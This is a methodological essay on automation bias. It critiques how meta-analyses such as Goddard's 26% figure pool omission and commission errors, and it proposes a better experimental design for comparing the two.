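Direct experience of errors does not always make people more careful. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI figures either all correct or all wrong, and this had no significant effect on how people judged the next seven. In AutoCAMS, students checked more carefully for two hours after one early wrong diagnosis. The difference may depend on whether people recognised the errors. An AutoCAMS student who ordered the wrong repair saw the warning light stay on, but someone who accepted three wrong emissions figures had no reason to think less of the AI unless she had spotted the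 mistakes.

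## What pooled figures can and cannot show

The 2012 review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice from an aid raises the risk of a wrong clinical decision by 26%. This figure is often used to represent the whole literature, but it is an average over four small studies, three of which tested how doctors read electrocardiograms (ECGs). Goddard's thesis contains the counts behind it.

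### Four studies behind the 26%

The reviewers screened 13,821 papers and kept 74. They pooled only four, all from healthcare, because these had similar methods and compared people using a faulty aid with people using none. In the studies by Hillson, Tsai and Southern, doctors read ECGs with or without a wrong computer interpretation. In Sowan's study, nurses looked for mistakes in children's drug infusions, using either computer-generated or handwritten orders.

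The counts and relative risks below are Goddard's, and the last two columns follow from the counts.

| Study | Errors with the aid | Errors without | Relative risk | Excess rate | Share of correct decisions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillson, 1995 | 55/63 = 87% | 40/57 = 70% | 1.24 | 17 points | 57% |
| Tsai, 2003 | 93/180 = 52% | 78/180 = 43% | 1.19 | 8 points | 15% |
| Sowan, 2006 | 38/72 = 53% | 29/72 = 40% | 1.31 | 13 points | 21% |
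| Southern, 2009 | 45/112 = 40% | 25/98 = 26% | 1.57 | 15 points | 20% |
| All four | 231/427 = 54% | 172/407 = 42% | 1.26 | 12 points | 21% |

The pooled relative risk of 1.26 (95% interval 1.11 to 1.44) means that errors rose from about 42 in 100 to 54 in 100. The 26% is a relative increase in errors, not a rise of 26 percentage points or the share of wrong advice that people follow. Rosbach and colleagues still quote the figure in their 2026 pathology paper and credit it to Lyell and Coiera.

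Goddard describes all the pooled errors as commission errors. That fits the ECG studies, but overlooking a mistake in an infusion, as nurses did in Sowan's study, is closer to an omission error. Without Sowan's study, the pooled estimate stays at about 1.26 but covers only ECG reading, and the review has no pooled figure for omission errors.

A standard test found no sign that the four relative risks differed by more than chance. This is weak evidence that the effect is constant, because a test on four small studies could miss large differences. The share of correct decisions lost ranged from 15% to 57% across the same studies, and even that spread could be due to chance.

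Relative risk also makes the differences look smaller. Hillson's doctors were wrong 70% of the time without the aid, so their relative risk could not have exceeded 1.43 even if they had been wrong every time with it. Hillson's study still has 43% of the weight in the average, with only 14% of the observations, because relative risk is easier to estimate precisely when errors are common.

Goddard's text describes 56 physicians with a wrong interpretation and 49 without one in Southern's study, but the meta-analysis uses double those numbers, 112 and 98, probably because each physician gave two answers. Two answers from one person carry less information than one answer from each of two people, so the pooled interval is probably a little too narrow.

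Applying the pooled ratio of 1.26 to another task could give a badly wrong estimate. In the prescribing experiment, students left out a safe medicine 7% of the time without alerts. Multiplying that rate by 1.26 gives a predicted 9% with a false alert, but the actual rate was 64%.

### Ranges and rankings in the same review

The review also covers negative consultations, in which people change a right answer to a wrong one. Westbrook and McKibbon found rates of 7% and 11%. Goddard also includes two studies of diagnostic software. Friedman found negative consultations in 6% of cases and changes from wrong to right in 12%. Berner found 21 negative consultations in 272 cases, or 8%. Goddard did not pool the four studies because they had no control groups. Their rates all fall between 6% and 11%, but they depend on how often the source was wrong, as does the 5.2% in Goddard's own experiment.

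Goddard compares the two types of error in only a few sentences of the review. Many of the studies reported errors as a single total. Goddard notes that Skitka's group found more commission than omission errors in two studies, but that a 1997 aviation study by Mosier and colleagues found 55% omission errors and no commission errors.

That last result is probably a mistake. The 1998 study of pilots and the false fire warning also had an omission rate of 55%, and every pilot in it shut down the healthy engine. If the 1997 paper was an earlier account of the same flights, the commission rate was 100%, and the 0% may be the share of pilots who resisted the warning. Commission errors were more common than omission errors in all of these aviation studies, but a reader who relied on the review would think the studies disagree.

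### Newer reviews combine other things

None of the 2025 and 2026 meta-analyses discussed here pools omission and commission errors separately, partly because the vocabulary has changed. Researchers who study AI advice now usually write about over-reliance and under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how to measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance in this sense is close to commission error, but under-reliance differs from omission error because a person can reject correct advice only if the aid gave some.

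*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pooled six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. The participants read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs or endoscopy images, gave a diagnosis, saw an AI's opinion and then gave a final diagnosis. When the AI contradicted them, they changed their minds 28% of the time.

Cabitza and colleagues compared right answers that participants gave up after wrong advice with right answers they kept. The pooled log odds ratio is −1.83 in the text and −1.50 in the table, which convert to roughly 14% and 18% of right first answers lost. When participants' first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer about two thirds of the time. The researchers conclude that under-use is the bigger obstacle, which may well be true of second opinions. But the AI gave an opinion on every case, so no one could make an omission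 error by taking the lack of an opinion to mean that nothing was wrong.

The results also varied widely between the six experiments. I², the estimated share of the variation that reflects real differences rather than chance, was between 79% and 98% for the pooled measures. The pooled averages therefore depend on which experiments were included and may not match the result of any single one.

Meta-analyses of medical imaging come closer to counting missed problems. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* (2025) combined 23 studies. In the pooled results, clinicians found 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it (sensitivity), and correctly cleared 87% of healthy cases with AI and 82% without it (specificity). The difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant.

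These averages include every case, whether the AI was right or wrong, so they can hide a large number of omission errors. Suppose an AI marks 80% of cancers. Without it, readers find 75% of the cancers it would mark and 30% of those it would miss, or 66% overall. With it, they find 95% of the marked cancers and 15% of the unmarked ones, or 79% overall. The overall figures in this invented example match the pooled sensitivities, yet readers using the AI find only half as many of the cancers it missed as they would without it.

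False alarms are harder to pool because researchers report them less consistently. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance in CT-Based Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2026) includes five studies that counted false positives per lung scan. Four showed an increase with AI, ranging from 0.05 to 1.86 per scan. The reviewers did not calculate an average because four of the studies gave no standard deviations and the studies defined false positives differently.

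Other recent reviews do not try to estimate either rate. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and defined both errors, but they examined causes, explanations, AI literacy and differences between people. They also chose to treat automation bias and complacency as the same thing.

The underlying experiments often can't provide figures for both types of error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and counted only commission errors. It could not assess omission errors because participants always saw the AI's recommendation before they had a chance to correct anything.

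### An average that depends on the arithmetic

Without a suitable meta-analysis, a reader might try to average the results from the five settings. The table lists the results for which the number of opportunities for error is known or the same people could make both kinds of error. A dash means there is no unaided baseline to subtract, and "none" means errors did not rise.

| Setting | Error | Opportunities | Baseline | Raw rate | Excess rate | Share of correct decisions lost |
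|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight task, students | Omission | 40 people × 6 | 3% | 41% | 38 points | 39% |
| | Commission | 40 people × 6 | – | 65% | – | – |
| Simulated flights, airline pilots | Omission | Several each | – | 55% | – | – |
| | Commission | 1 each | – | 100% | – | – |
| Process control 2008, first failures | Omission | 10 people × 1 | – | 80% | – | – |
| | Commission | 23 people × 1 | – | 74% | – | – |
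| Process control 2012 | Commission | 42 people × 1 | 7% | 43% | 36 points | 38% |
| Prescribing, students | Omission | 356 scenarios, 120 people | 49% | 78% | 29 points | 56% |
| | Commission | 356 scenarios, 120 people | 7% | 64% | 57 points | 61% |
| Breast screening 2004 | Omission | 20 people × 9 | 54% | 79% | 25 points | 54% |
| | Commission | 20 people × 12 | 13% | 8% | −5 points | None |
| Breast screening 2026 | Omission | 10 people × 14 | 29% | 61% | 32 points | 45% |
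| | Commission | 10 people × 14 | 79% | 61% | −18 points | None |
| Diagnosis, Tsai's ECG study | Commission | 180 readings | 43% | 52% | 8 points | 15% |

Six of these studies have a raw rate for both errors. The commission rate divided by the omission rate is 1.6 for the students in the flight task, 1.8 for the pilots, 0.9 for process control, 0.8 for prescribing, and 0.1 and 1.0 for the two screening studies. The average is 1.05, which suggests that the two errors are about equally common. Dividing the same omission rates by the commission rates instead gives an average of 2.4, which suggests that omission errors are more than twice as common.

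A geometric mean avoids this contradiction because it multiplies the ratios and takes a root instead of adding them. It gives 0.78 commission errors for each omission error, so omission errors rank as more common. Leaving out the 2004 screening study, which contributes one group of 20 readers, raises the figure to 1.17 and reverses the ranking.

The rates measure different things, so better arithmetic would not solve the problem. In the 2026 screening study, for example, the two raw rates are equal, but the commission rate mostly reflects how suspicious the readers were before they had any prompts. In prescribing, omission errors have the higher raw rate, but commission errors have the higher excess rate. Subtracting the baselines would help, but only three of the six studies have a baseline for both types of error.

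Baselines also differ widely within a single type of task. *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026) found an average gain of 13 percentage points in sensitivity with AI. Without AI, physicians found 46% of fractures in one study and 93% in another. The second group could have gained at most 7 points, but it had far more correct readings that physicians could change to wrong ones when the AI missed a fracture.

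Some rates also rest on a single event, as the pilots' 100% does, and some come from first failures only. In process control, the omission rate fell from 80% at the first unflagged fault to 22% at the second. Testing each student on six unflagged faults would therefore produce a much lower rate than testing each on one.

Pooled figures also depend on whether each rate counts people or events. In Skitka's second experiment, the omission rate was 31% per event, but about half of the crews missed at least one. A meta-analyst who compared a per-event rate from one study with a per-crew rate from another would see a difference between the studies where none existed.

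### Who took part, and how many times

A pooled rate for "people" also depends on how many of them were beginners. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching and trust in radiography* (2025), wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students. A sample with more students would have shown a larger overall drop, even if everyone behaved the same way.

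The range was wider in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. False marks cut the share of scans rated unremarkable by 40 percentage points among inexperienced readers, 13 among moderately experienced readers and zero among the most experienced. The 18-point average is not close to the result for either the inexperienced or the most experienced readers.

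Including laypeople can distort pooled figures further. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias had experts doing tasks that fitted their work. The survey's explanation is that many participants had no incentive to review the AI's suggestions properly. A count of nine to four would hide this difference between participants, and so would a pooled rate in which online workers, who are cheap to recruit in large numbers, outweighed the experts.

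Most of these experiments also take many decisions from each person. In the 2004 screening study, the 180 chances for an omission error came from 20 readers who each looked at the same nine cancers. If some readers are more careful than others, each reader's decisions are correlated, and the standard correction is to divide the total number of decisions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of decisions per person and *ρ* is the correlation between decisions by the same person. With *m* = 9 and a modest *ρ* of 0.2, the 180 decisions carry about as much information as 69 independent ones. The nine cancers need a similar correction, because one cancer that every reader missed would add 20 errors.

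Analysts can easily make mistakes when correcting for repeated decisions by the same person. Cabitza and colleagues aimed to make this correction in a study of seven specialists and 12 spinal X-rays. They report that participants deferred to the AI 44% of the time, with a 95% interval of 39% to 50%. If each specialist read each X-ray once, there were 84 readings. Even if all 84 were independent, the interval would be wider, from about 33% to 55%. A study with too narrow an interval gets too much weight in a pooled average.

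### From rates to totals

Even a perfect estimate of the two rates would not show which error happens more often in a year. Data from *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment with an AI that was right in 75% of trials, illustrate this. Participants followed wrong advice in 15.3% of all trials, overrode wrong advice in 9.7%, and overrode correct advice in 20.8%.

| | Rejected correct advice | Followed wrong advice |
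|---|---|---|
| Share of all trials | 20.8% | 15.3% |
| Opportunities | 75% of trials | 25% of trials |
| Rate per opportunity | 28% | 61% |

Participants received three times as much good advice as bad, so rejecting good advice was the more common mistake overall, even though they were more than twice as likely to err when the advice was bad.

The imbalance is far greater in screening, where few people have the disease. Suppose an aid checks 10,000 people, 60 of whom have it. The aid misses 12 of the 60 and falsely marks 994 of the 9,940 healthy people. Suppose also that a missing mark raises the reader's error rate by 25 percentage points and a false mark raises it by 5.

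| | Missed disease | False recall |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | 12 | 994 |
| Excess rate | 25 points | 5 points |
| Extra errors | 3 | About 50 |
| Harm, if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false recall | 30 | 50 |
| Harm, if a miss is 100 times as bad | 300 | 50 |

The excess rate is five times as high for omission errors as for commission errors, but there are 50 extra recalls of healthy people and only three extra missed cases. The missed cases do more harm in total if missing a case is more than about 17 times as bad as recalling a healthy person.

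No experiment on automation bias can determine how much weight to give each kind of error. That depends on what happens after the error, such as whether the next round of screening would find a missed disease in time and whether a recall means another scan or a biopsy. People who agree on all the error rates could still disagree about which error a hospital should work harder to prevent.

The totals also leave out the benefit of the aid's correct marks. The aid correctly marks 48 of the 60 cases, and if this raises detection in those cases by a little over 6 percentage points, readers gain back the three cases they lost. A designer also cannot assume that the excess rates will stay the same when the threshold changes, since readers who saw more false marks might begin to ignore them.

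### A design that could rank the two errors

Pooling supports the claim that wrong output from an aid raises errors on average. The error rate went up in all four of Goddard's pooled studies, and the whole interval around the average shows an increase. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that people both overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice, and that the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. But Goddard's average comes almost entirely from wrong ECG readings, so it gives little idea of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

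To tell which error is more common, researchers would need to measure both in the same people, on the same task, with an unaided baseline for each. Lyell and colleagues did this for prescribing, but they put both of the aid's failures in the same scenario. A better experiment would show each person several cases where the aid only missed a problem and several where it only raised a false alarm, in random order. Then neither error rate would depend on a single event, and neither kind of failure would always follow the other.

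The researchers would also have to choose the main measure before seeing the data and report the first failure of each kind separately from later ones. Alberdi and colleagues argue that how people use computer help depends on the case, the person's skill and the design of the tool. That is a reason to publish results for every person and case instead of only averages. Other researchers could then calculate whichever measure they needed.

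Such an experiment would have to be large. The shares of correct decisions lost in prescribing, 56% and 61%, differ by about five percentage points, and the uncertainty in that difference is slightly larger than the difference itself. Researchers would need about 1,200 students instead of 120 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. If several groups ran smaller versions with the same design, a meta-analyst could compare the two error rates within each study and then pool the differences, which would avoid comparing one study's commission rate with another study's omission rate.
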